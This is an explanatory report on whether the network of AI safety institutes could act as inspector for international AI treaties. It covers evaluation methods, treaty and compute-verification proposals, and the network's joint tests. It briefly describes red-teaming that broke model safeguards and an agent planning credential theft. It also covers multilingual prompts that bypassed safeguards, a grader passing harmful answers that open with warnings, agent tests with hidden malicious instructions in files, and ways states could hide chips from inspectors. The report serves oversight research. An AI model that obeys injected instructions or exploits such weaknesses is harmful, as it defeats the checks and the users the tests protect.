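# The International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a Possible Inspector for AI Treaties

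## The institutes, their network and the difference between testing and verifying

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that test advanced AI models, study their risks and compare methods. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its two best-known members have also changed their names. The British AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "AI safety institute" is still a convenient term for all the members.

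People who want governments to agree on limits to AI development have taken an interest in the institutes because such an agreement needs an inspector, and the institutes are among the few public bodies whose staff already test the most advanced models.

### Why Britain and the United States founded institutes

Before the autumn of 2023, governments had almost no means of their own to test advanced AI. On 26 October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that they had some incentive to compete to build the best models quickest. He did not want the public to rely on them "marking their own homework", and he thought only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also declined to rush into regulation, because he saw no way to write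 sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. That left the option of an institute, a public body that could examine models but had no power to forbid them.

Sunak made that announcement a week before the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and launched the institute there. According to Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, the institute grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government had announced that April and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

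The United States announced its institute during the summit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and would support the tasks that President Biden had given the department in an executive order that same week. Its work would include standards for the safety, security and testing of models, ways of authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers. The two institutes had somewhat different origins, since Britain wanted a check on companies that it did not intend to regulate soon, while the United States was adding a new subject to an old standards agency.

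On the summit's second day, a smaller group agreed to cooperate on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of that session, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The governments planned to have outsiders evaluate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) before and after release, and to share the outcomes with countries where a model would be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said this proved wrong both the people who had opposed inviting China and those who had thought an agreement with it impossible. But China did not join the testing agreement. The eleven governmental parties to that agreement were the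 same eleven that signed the network's founding text six months later.

The institutes had narrow powers from the start. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British institute three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and academia on a voluntary basis. It said the institute was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Araujo and colleagues group the American and Japanese institutes with the British one as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that have a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. They also report critics' concern that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, could make them somewhat less impartial.

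### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a test of what a given AI model can do or tends to do. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes four kinds, with examples from the institute's first months:

- Automated assessments put a fixed set of questions to many models, for a broad and shallow picture. On 101 microbiology questions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
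- In red-teaming, specialists spend time with a model and try to draw out dangerous abilities or to break its safeguards. Users in one such project got past a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting.
- Human uplift evaluations compare what a person can do with the model's help against what the same sort of person can do with existing tools such as web search.
- Agent evaluations give a model tools and a goal and see how far it gets alone. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, had one told to steal a student's login details. The agent planned the attack, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, then failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from.

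The scores are old and don't measure later models, but the methods show what a test can establish. When a model succeeds at a dangerous task, testers know it has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence, because a better prompt or better tools might have brought the ability out. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". British ministers warned in 2023 that evaluators may underestimate what a system can do. This is one reason the institute refuses to designate any system as "safe".

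AISI also chooses which models to evaluate. In early 2024 it did not have the staff to evaluate every model that companies released, so it picked models by their estimated risk, based on factors such as training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) and how widely people would be able to use them. That is a sensible way to use two dozen researchers, but it covers only models that the institute already knows about.

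### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the Seoul summit, the second in the series, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) on 21 May. They affirmed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network that would speed up the science of AI safety, and they wanted their technical methods to be complementary and interoperable so that one institute could use another's work. The statement also lists steps they "may" take: sharing information about models "as appropriate", monitoring harms and incidents, exchanging or jointly building evaluations, and setting up shared technical resources.

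*Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, the UK government's press release of the same day, said that the cooperation "will include" sharing information about models, their capabilities and their risks. The signatories had not promised this. The Seoul Statement binds nobody to do anything, so anyone hoping to base inspections on it should not rely on the release's wording.

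The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the launch in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Germany and Italy, though they had signed at Seoul, were not among the founding members, and Kenya, which had not signed, was. (Germany has since dealt with Britain directly: UK AISI published a joint statement by the two countries on advanced AI safety and security in June 2026.) Shortly before the launch the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed the members in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its findings, with those of Araujo and colleagues, give this picture of the ten:

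| Member | Body in autumn 2024 | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million until 2030 (Araujo and colleagues); about £50 million a year (CSIS) |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute, in NIST | $10 million for 2024/2025 |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | €46.5 million to set up |
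| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | $37 million to set up, in 2022 |
| South Korea | Institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | No figure |
| Canada | Institute in preparation | C$50 million, period unspecified |
| France | Evaluation programme of two public research bodies, LNE and Inria | Unclear |
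| Australia | No institute yet | None |
| Kenya | No institute yet | None |

The two British figures are hard to reconcile, and CSIS attributes its own only to unnamed sources. By either figure, Britain was well ahead of most other members, whose budgets CSIS put at around $10 million a year. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each. Only the European Commission's AI Office had a regulatory role. Two members had no institute, although one of them, Australia, has since created one, and UK AISI announced a closer partnership with it in May 2026. An inspectorate made up of these bodies would therefore have had members with very unequal resources and different roles.

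The mission statement that the members published at the launch calls the network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world" and sets four priorities (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The members plan to research the risks and capabilities of advanced systems. They plan to work towards common best practice in testing, perhaps through joint exercises in which several institutes run the same tests on the same models. They want shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test result. They also want to bring in countries at all levels of development by sharing information and technical tools. Each of the four paragraphs on these priorities contains the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and in the first two the phrase applies to the sharing of results.

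The mission statement's omissions matter more for an inspector. It gives the network no legal powers, secretariat or budget, and does not oblige any member to show the others a model. The United States became the first chair, but according to NIST's fact sheet for the event, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, the members had still to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet. CSIS thought that by default the network had no hierarchy and either made decisions by consensus or let members opt in to whatever they liked.

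The fact sheet mentions more than $11 million, which is a sum of separate pledges from governments and philanthropies for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, audio and text. Each donor spends its own money, so the sum is not a network budget. According to the same document, on the day the network gathered, the United States also set up a domestic task force in which the US institute would work with the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks. A treaty inspector would most need to see these tests, which the United States arranged to run domestically.

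In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorts the institutes' information by what would happen if it leaked and by whether it belongs to a company. She thinks the two institutes should by default share evaluation standards, testing software and lessons on how to run an institute. Detailed test methods, and results for models already on the market, need case-by-case judgment. She would keep access to unreleased models and pre-release test results from the network for now, and perhaps share them with a trusted ally.

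She argues that because companies give the institutes access voluntarily, a company that sees its secrets shared among ten governments can simply stop cooperating. A leak might also reveal to a rival state which lines of research are promising, or help a criminal draw a dangerous ability out of a model. She acknowledges that wider sharing would build trust, avoid duplicated work and make it harder for developers to seek out the weakest rules. Her proposal is not British or American policy, but it fits the cautious wording of the mission statement. CSIS adds that the law may prevent some institutes from sharing sensitive information about models even if they want to.

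### Why a test cannot find a hidden model

Suppose a treaty forbids any model able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. A company submits model A to an institute. The testers question it for three weeks, and it gives working guidance. They needed only a good test and access to A to show that it is dangerous and that the company has broken the rule.

Now suppose that A gives no such guidance. The institute has learned something about A, subject to the usual doubts about elicitation. But the same company, or a ministry in the same country, may be training model B in an undeclared data centre, and even a perfect test of A would not reveal it. Somebody has to find B by other means, such as tracing chips, inspecting data centres or talking to insiders, and most of these require a right of access to places the other party would prefer to keep closed.

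Verification differs from evaluation in that it checks whether a party keeps to an agreed rule, which includes looking for what the party has not declared. Evaluation can be one part of verification. A treaty that limits what models can do requires someone to measure their capabilities, and the institutes are good candidates for that. If a treaty instead limits training compute or stops large training runs, testing the finished model gives at best a hint about compliance, and the inspector mainly has to check hardware and records.

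Writers on international AI governance drew this distinction before the network existed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) divides the functions that the world might need into two broad groups. The first, science and technology, includes safety research and building consensus on risks. The second, rulemaking and enforcement, includes setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. The network's mission statement falls almost wholly in the first group, though it also covers some work on standards. The founders of the British institute listed methods to verify compliance with the rules of Britain or other countries among the projects it "may pursue". But this was an idea for research into tools that a regulator could use, and they did not give the institute the task of checking anyone's compliance.

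### Why a slowdown would need an inspector

Several published plans for a safe transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, depend on governments agreeing to slow or halt development for a time, and at least one of them gives AI safety institutes the job of checking compliance. A government that holds back gives up commercial and military advantage, and if a rival carries on in secret, it loses its lead without removing the danger. A cautious government will therefore refuse to sign, or will sign and hedge with a secret programme of its own. Sunak's complaint about companies that mark their own homework applies even more to states, since no higher authority can force a state to submit to checks. Reliable inspection gives governments more reason to sign and comply, because each party can expect to learn of a breach early enough to respond.

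The case for using the network as a treaty inspector is that the institutes already exist, have technical staff and have some access to unreleased models. A new international agency would start with none of these and might take years to negotiate. But the institutes' access depends on goodwill, and an inspector must be able to look even when the inspected party objects. An institute that began to insist on this might lose the cooperation that makes it useful now, unless governments first gave it a legal right of access.

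## What treaty proposals ask of an inspector

Between November 2024 and November 2025, researchers published four detailed accounts of how governments could check one another's compliance with an AI agreement. Only one gives the AI safety institutes a central role. The other three deal mostly with chips and data centres, which the institutes do not inspect.

### A treaty with the institutes at its centre

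In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten review the agreements proposed since 2023 and recommend their own, a "conditional AI safety treaty". Under it, developers could continue building large models only if the institutes judged the risks acceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and they think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

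The rules would apply above a threshold of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations of a computer. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and outsiders can count it. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold between 10^21 FLOP (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) and 10^25, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues name no figure themselves and would let the institutes choose the number, decide how to calculate it, revise it and add other measures. That alone would be a large change, because institutes that now advise governments would decide which developers the rules cover.

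Above the threshold, developers would face several checks:

- The institutes or other public bodies would evaluate and red-team the model during its development, at intervals that the institutes approve. They would have "grey-box" or "white-box" access, which means that testers can examine some or all of a model's inner workings and do more than type questions into it.
- The institutes could demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level.
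- Accredited private firms could audit the developer's information security (how well it guards the model against theft) and its governance (whether it has sound procedures and a staff that takes safety seriously).

Cloud companies would also report their customers' use of compute to a "designated authority", and someone would have to track the chip supply using customs data, financial records, satellite images, energy use and on-site inspections. Scholefield and colleagues do not assign this work to the institutes. They suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states.

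The proposed treaty would give the network less power than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a network of institutes "with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". Under the paper's recommendations, if the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would then have to make the developer stop. A pause would therefore depend on governments acting on the network's finding.

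The proposals also set out no procedure for disagreements between institutes, which could easily arise. The American institute might, for example, clear a model that the British one considers too dangerous. The proposals cite researchers at the Oxford Martin School who think an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so the institutes would have to recognise one another's results. In practice the American institute would test most of the leading American models, and everyone else, including China, would have to rely on its results.

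The finding would also be hard to reach. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations cannot give total confidence. The British institute refuses to call any system safe, but this treaty would require it to come close to doing so.

Tests can also overstate a model's danger. Luca Righetti argues that a model that does well on a test of biological knowledge may be of no use to an amateur who wants to make a weapon. He proposes that testers start with the decision a government might have to make and design experiments convincing enough to justify it. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. A treaty inspector would need such tests more than the institutes do today, because a pause would be very costly and the developer's government would contest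 weak evidence.

### What a limit on training obliges someone to measure

Suppose that a treaty forbids any training run of more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer owns 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 FLOP a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the developer gets 40% of the top speed out of them. Then:

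- 10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP a second × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second
- 10^25 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^18 FLOP a second) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

So the developer could reach the limit within a month, in one building, and a few more days would break the treaty.

Testing the finished model would give an institute only weak evidence of a breach, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. A very capable model may have stayed within the cap while a weaker one exceeded it. To know whether the developer complied, an inspector has to know that the 10,000 chips exist and what they were doing that month. Scholefield and colleagues recommend evaluations during development, but these would help only if the developer had declared the run.

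### Counting chips and watching their use

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Both wrote from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that warns against building superintelligence with present methods. They assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to evade inspection. They chose three policy goals to illustrate the range of verification methods, and do not claim that these are the best aims for a treaty.

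One goal is to know where the AI chips are. Countries would declare the data centres that hold them and keep a register of the chips. Inspectors would visit, check that a sample of the registered chips was present, and install cameras to make sure that none left. This needs no new technology. Chips could instead report their own location by timing their exchanges with servers around the world. But a state that extracted a chip's secret key could make another chip answer in its place, and Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that a secure version was at least two years away. A quicker option might be to fit existing chips with a separate secure processor, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and about a year to produce and fit.

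They would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction of those are likely to house such chips. They think a search for hidden sites may be effective if a treaty covers only very large ones, for example those with more than 50,000 chips, which is far more than the 10,000 in the example.

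Another goal is to show that known chips are not being used for a large training run. A data centre could keep a log of its work and prove enough of it to rule out a breach, which Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". In the example, running 10,000 chips for 29 days takes about 7 million chip-hours, and the same building has almost 88 million in a year, so the operator has to account for about 92% of the year's chip-hours. If a state could spread the forbidden run over ten such buildings, each would have to account for more than 99%, since small gaps in all ten would add up to the whole run.

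Scher and Thiergart discuss several ways to check such a log. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They would need the code, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

A less intrusive method is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Chips training a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips running a finished model to produce text need to exchange much less. Inspectors could have a data centre divide its chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. Each pod could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would examine the networking equipment and leave cameras behind, but they would never see any code. The limits might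 rule out work with images and video, and new training methods might get round them.

The remaining goal, showing that the results of model evaluations are authentic, is closest to the institutes' own work. A government that lets others test its model must show that the model it supplies is the one it uses, and neither side should learn more than agreed. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code approved by both sides. The chip could also confirm that the model's weights, the numbers set by training, match those of the model in use. They doubt that current chips are secure enough against a capable state, and they add that the science of evaluation is still young, so even an authentic test may not establish much.

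They still argue that verification is probably feasible, even at short notice, because states can often make up for missing technology by granting more physical access. This seems right for locating chips, since a person with a list and a camera can check their positions if the chips can't report them. It also holds for the limits on connections. Physical access helps less with repeating logged work, because someone still has to build a data centre that both governments trust, and it does nothing to fix the weakness of evaluations.

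Physical access is also hard to get, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into the buildings that house their most valuable computers. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this and say the vast majority of the approaches they describe need years of research before anyone could use them.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides the task differently, into four parts. For work that a state has declared, an inspector must confirm (1) that the models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and (2) that evaluation results and other claims about them are true. The inspector must also confirm (3) that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and (4) that nobody has hidden data centres or large collections of scattered chips. Testing models,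 as the institutes do, belongs to the second part. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

For these tasks they propose six layers of verification:

1. Security features in the chips. A chip could keep a trustworthy trace of its own activity for confidential analysis. This would give inspectors the fullest view, and some features of the kind are already common because they protect against hackers. But there are unsolved technical problems, an untrustworthy supplier could build in a weakness, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.
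2. Taps on the network. Devices vetted by both sides would intercept the data that chips exchange, and inspectors would compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but they still have to find or design suitable taps and work out how to analyse the traffic. The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chip.
3. Analogue sensors. Power meters and similar instruments would help to estimate how much work a data centre did in total. Inspectors would repeat samples of the declared work on a separate, physically secure cluster and check that the declared jobs add up to that total. This also works with existing chips. It needs sensors, trusted clusters and a reliable way to spot jobs that someone has written to deceive the check.
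4. Whistleblower programmes. Staff could report violations in confidence and with protection. Such programmes have precedents and could start now, but their success depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal they are.
5. Interviews with personnel. Inspectors would question staff and look for inconsistencies. This is also simple and has precedents, and it depends on how well people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them.
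6. National intelligence. Agencies would use informants, cyber operations and intercepted communications, as they already do. A state can do this without anyone's permission, but other states will find its evidence hard to check, and nobody knows how much it would find.

Baker and colleagues think that any one of the six layers could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. The layers are still a plan, and they expect that states could circumvent the three technical ones until research progresses substantially. No one has yet seriously tried to break most of the technology. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, so a treaty signed soon would depend heavily on informants, interviews and spies, and on inspectors in the buildings if the parties allowed them.

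The paper's list of open problems includes AI safety institutes as possible funders of the research and partners in trials. Those roles are useful, but they fall short of inspection. The paper also distinguishes compliance with a rule from the rule's effect. An inspector might prove that a model scored below some limit in a test and still not know whether the limit keeps anyone safe.

### A draft treaty with an inspectorate of its own

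A year after his paper with Thiergart, Aaron Scher and other colleagues at MIRI wrote a complete draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, stress that their figures are best guesses. The main limits are:

- States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the cap in the example.
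- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free.
- For models that already exist, states would ban further training of more than 10^23 FLOP.
- Owners would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility.

The limits would have an immediate effect, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

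A new Coalition Technical Body would handle verification, with its own director-general and divisions for chip tracking, chip use and research controls, among others. It would answer to an Executive Council made up at first of the United States and China. Countries would register their chip clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would monitor chip factories and continuously verify on site how declared data centres use their chips. If the body could not tell how some chips were being used, the operator would have to switch them off.

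Before a run in the monitored band, the developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP required. An American and a Chinese inspector on site would each have to approve the run in writing. The body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

Chips matter so much in this scheme because a large cluster can pass the limits quickly. The table applies the assumptions of the 29-day example to clusters of different sizes and includes Scher and colleagues' view of how hard those clusters are to find.

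| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the cluster, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | May become quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | Likely to be challenging |

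Scher and colleagues less cautiously assume that chips calculate with lower-precision numbers, which doubles their speed, and that utilization is 50%, so their times are about two and a half times shorter. They estimate that a cluster of 10,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, one of 1,000 in about 12 days and one of 100 in 117 days. They would have national authorities register all clusters larger than these by day 1, day 10 and day 100 respectively, just before clusters of each size could break the limit. The deadline for clusters of 16 chips is two years, which is also how long they would need to break the limit. A cluster of 100,000 chips could break it in under three hours, so registration on the first day would come too late, but such sites are hard to hide and many are already publicly known.

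Model evaluations have a small role in the draft. The technical body's own officials would test declared models, mainly to learn whether the FLOP limits are still appropriate given the capabilities developers can reach within them. No country would get access to another's model unless the owner agreed. The institutes do similar work, but these tests would help the inspector judge whether the rules need changing and would reveal little about who is breaking them. Scher and colleagues also list steps governments could take now, including work with China on evaluation standards for biological and similar risks, which would be closer to the institutes' present work.

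A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, an idea the draft borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours to inspectors approved by both sides, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory.

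The draft partly compensates for this. Both countries would do their own verification through their intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. But the veto would deprive the inspectorate of its strongest tool in the two countries where a secret project is most likely. After a breach, the council could call for more monitoring, the surrender of chips or sanctions. As a last resort, states could sabotage or even bomb the facilities building superintelligence.

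### Six requirements for an inspector

None of the four texts contains a list of what a treaty inspector needs. Between them they ask for six things, which the following summary puts under one name each:

- Access is a right to examine models and enter sites that holds even when the owner objects. Scholefield and colleagues want testers to see inside models during development, and Scher and colleagues want suspected sites open within a day. The European Commission has a legal power to inspect some models, but the institutes mostly depend on permission.
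- Detection is the ability to find work that nobody has declared.
- Reach means that the inspection covers all the states and developers that could break the rule. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without wider enforcement would fail in the same way, probably within a couple of years.
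- Independence is freedom from the control of those under inspection. None of the texts finds a wholly neutral party. Scher and colleagues instead put inspectors from two rival powers in the same room.
- Comparability means that the parties accept results from different testers as the same measurement. This applies to FLOP too, since experts disagree on whether a threshold should include the compute used after the main training run.
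- Consequence means that a finding triggers something, such as a pause, a further inspection or sanctions. A refusal to cooperate can count as a finding, and Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may presume a violation from it, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

How much each requirement matters depends on the treaty. A limit on what models can do requires above all comparability and access to models, while a cap on training compute requires detection and access to data centres. In the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the institutes would mainly need access to models, comparability and enough independence for others to trust their findings. Another body would look for undeclared work. Any treaty needs reach and consequence, which governments would largely have to supply.

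### Whether anyone could find a hidden project

The strongest reason to doubt that any inspector could meet these requirements is that a state that wants superintelligence badly enough can hide chips, spread them over many small sites and train a model across all of them. A supply of unrecorded chips already exists. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and 10,000 would be enough for the 29-day run.

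Cheating also becomes harder to detect over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 chips and 29 days today would take about 1,100 chips for the same 29 days after two years, and about 40 after five. Inspectors can find a cluster of 10,000 chips fairly easily but might never find one of 40. Scher and colleagues say that on this trend ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

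They propose slowing the trend by restricting research as well as training. The draft would forbid work that makes general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They think monitoring compliance is feasible because few people can do this research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, which might well reveal a large programme. However, Scher and colleagues concede that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice it.

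Scher and Thiergart say an inspector should make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, but need not make it impossible. For example, it could make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. The 29-day run would then take about eight years, by which time other states might have found it or the treaty might have served its purpose. This standard is reasonable, but it applies to compute, so a hundredfold delay would offer less protection every year if researchers kept making training more efficient.

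Baker and colleagues argue that more independent layers of verification make a treaty safer, because a cheat who defeats one must also get past the others. This argument will be stronger once the technical layers work. Until then, states would rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. These can fail together, because a government can weaken all three by keeping a project small and its staff loyal or frightened.

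Scher and colleagues reply that states would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were widespread, and that people inside a secret project would then share the fear and have a reason to report it. They propose offering these people asylum and protecting their families. Their argument is plausible, but nobody can test it in advance, and speaking out would be far more dangerous in some countries than in others. They write that it is hard to predict how successful the treaty's safeguards would be. They expect that world leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

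## The joint tests of 2024 and 2025

A treaty that limits what AI models can do would depend on comparable test results. The network's members practised producing such results in three joint testing exercises, presented in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In late 2024 the British and American institutes also jointly tested two models before their release.

### The pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, so that the members would have results to discuss in San Francisco. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they tested Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had already released this model with open weights, which means that anyone can download its parameters. The institutes used three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models):

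- GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.
- SQuAD 2.0 asks about short passages of text. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, so it catches models that invent one.
- MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. Only the American institute ran it.

The institutes knew that the first two tests were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, but they used them anyway because they mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together.

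On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but the American team measured 96.4% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The British team measured 94.8%. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways and allowed answers of different lengths. After they aligned these settings, the Singaporean team's result rose to 96.2%.

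The gap was wider on SQuAD 2.0, though this time no institute had made a mistake. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and measured 73.3%. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5%. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions and got 82.7%. This is the elicitation problem in a harmless setting, since the same model scored nine points higher with the most carefully developed prompts than with basic ones. The institutes responded by reporting the range of scores across prompting methods. They also discussed fixing and registering a test's design in advance. Reporting the range is honest, but a treaty with a numerical limit would also need a rule for choosing one score from it.

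On MMMLU the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American team had supplied reasoning examples in English only, and the members thought native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, and the members presented it in Paris in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full report on its language tests, lists nine participants: the three leaders, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The United States is not on the list. It contributed only input and analysis to a separate cybersecurity part, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

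The language tests used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. The institutes translated 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing over 6,000 translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break a model's safeguards. Singapore ran all the tests. A third model graded the responses, and speakers of each language then checked them. When they disagreed with the model, their verdict counted.

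Averaged over the languages, people judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Rates in the other languages were generally a little lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. Safeguards were weakest against prompts written to bypass them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably.

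The automated grader was a bigger problem. It disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Telugu (15.0%) and Japanese (18.9%). It often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned possible legal issues but also explained what the sample needed, so the grader passed the response and the human reviewer failed it. With errors this large, the grader alone could not have reliably measured the gap between English and Japanese.

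The testers also had trouble agreeing on what to measure. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal and the test was void. A treaty would probably deal more with weapons than with copyright, but its parties would still have to agree on what counts as forbidden help.

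The British institute ran the cybersecurity part on Mistral Large. It used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, and gave the model ten attempts at each task. Japan and South Korea translated tasks to see whether the language affected the model's hacking ability. In its summary, the network gave lessons about method but no scores. It also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release, although a treaty inspector would have to make that judgment.

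### Agents

The third exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants as in the language tests. The United States did not take part, but its officials attended the network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, where the members published the results, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The testers used a version of Cybench that the American institute had written.

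Singapore led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks, on fraud, phishing and impersonation. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed by refusing. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction that the agent had to ignore. In the rest, the user's request was vague or accidentally risky, so a careful agent would ask a question first.

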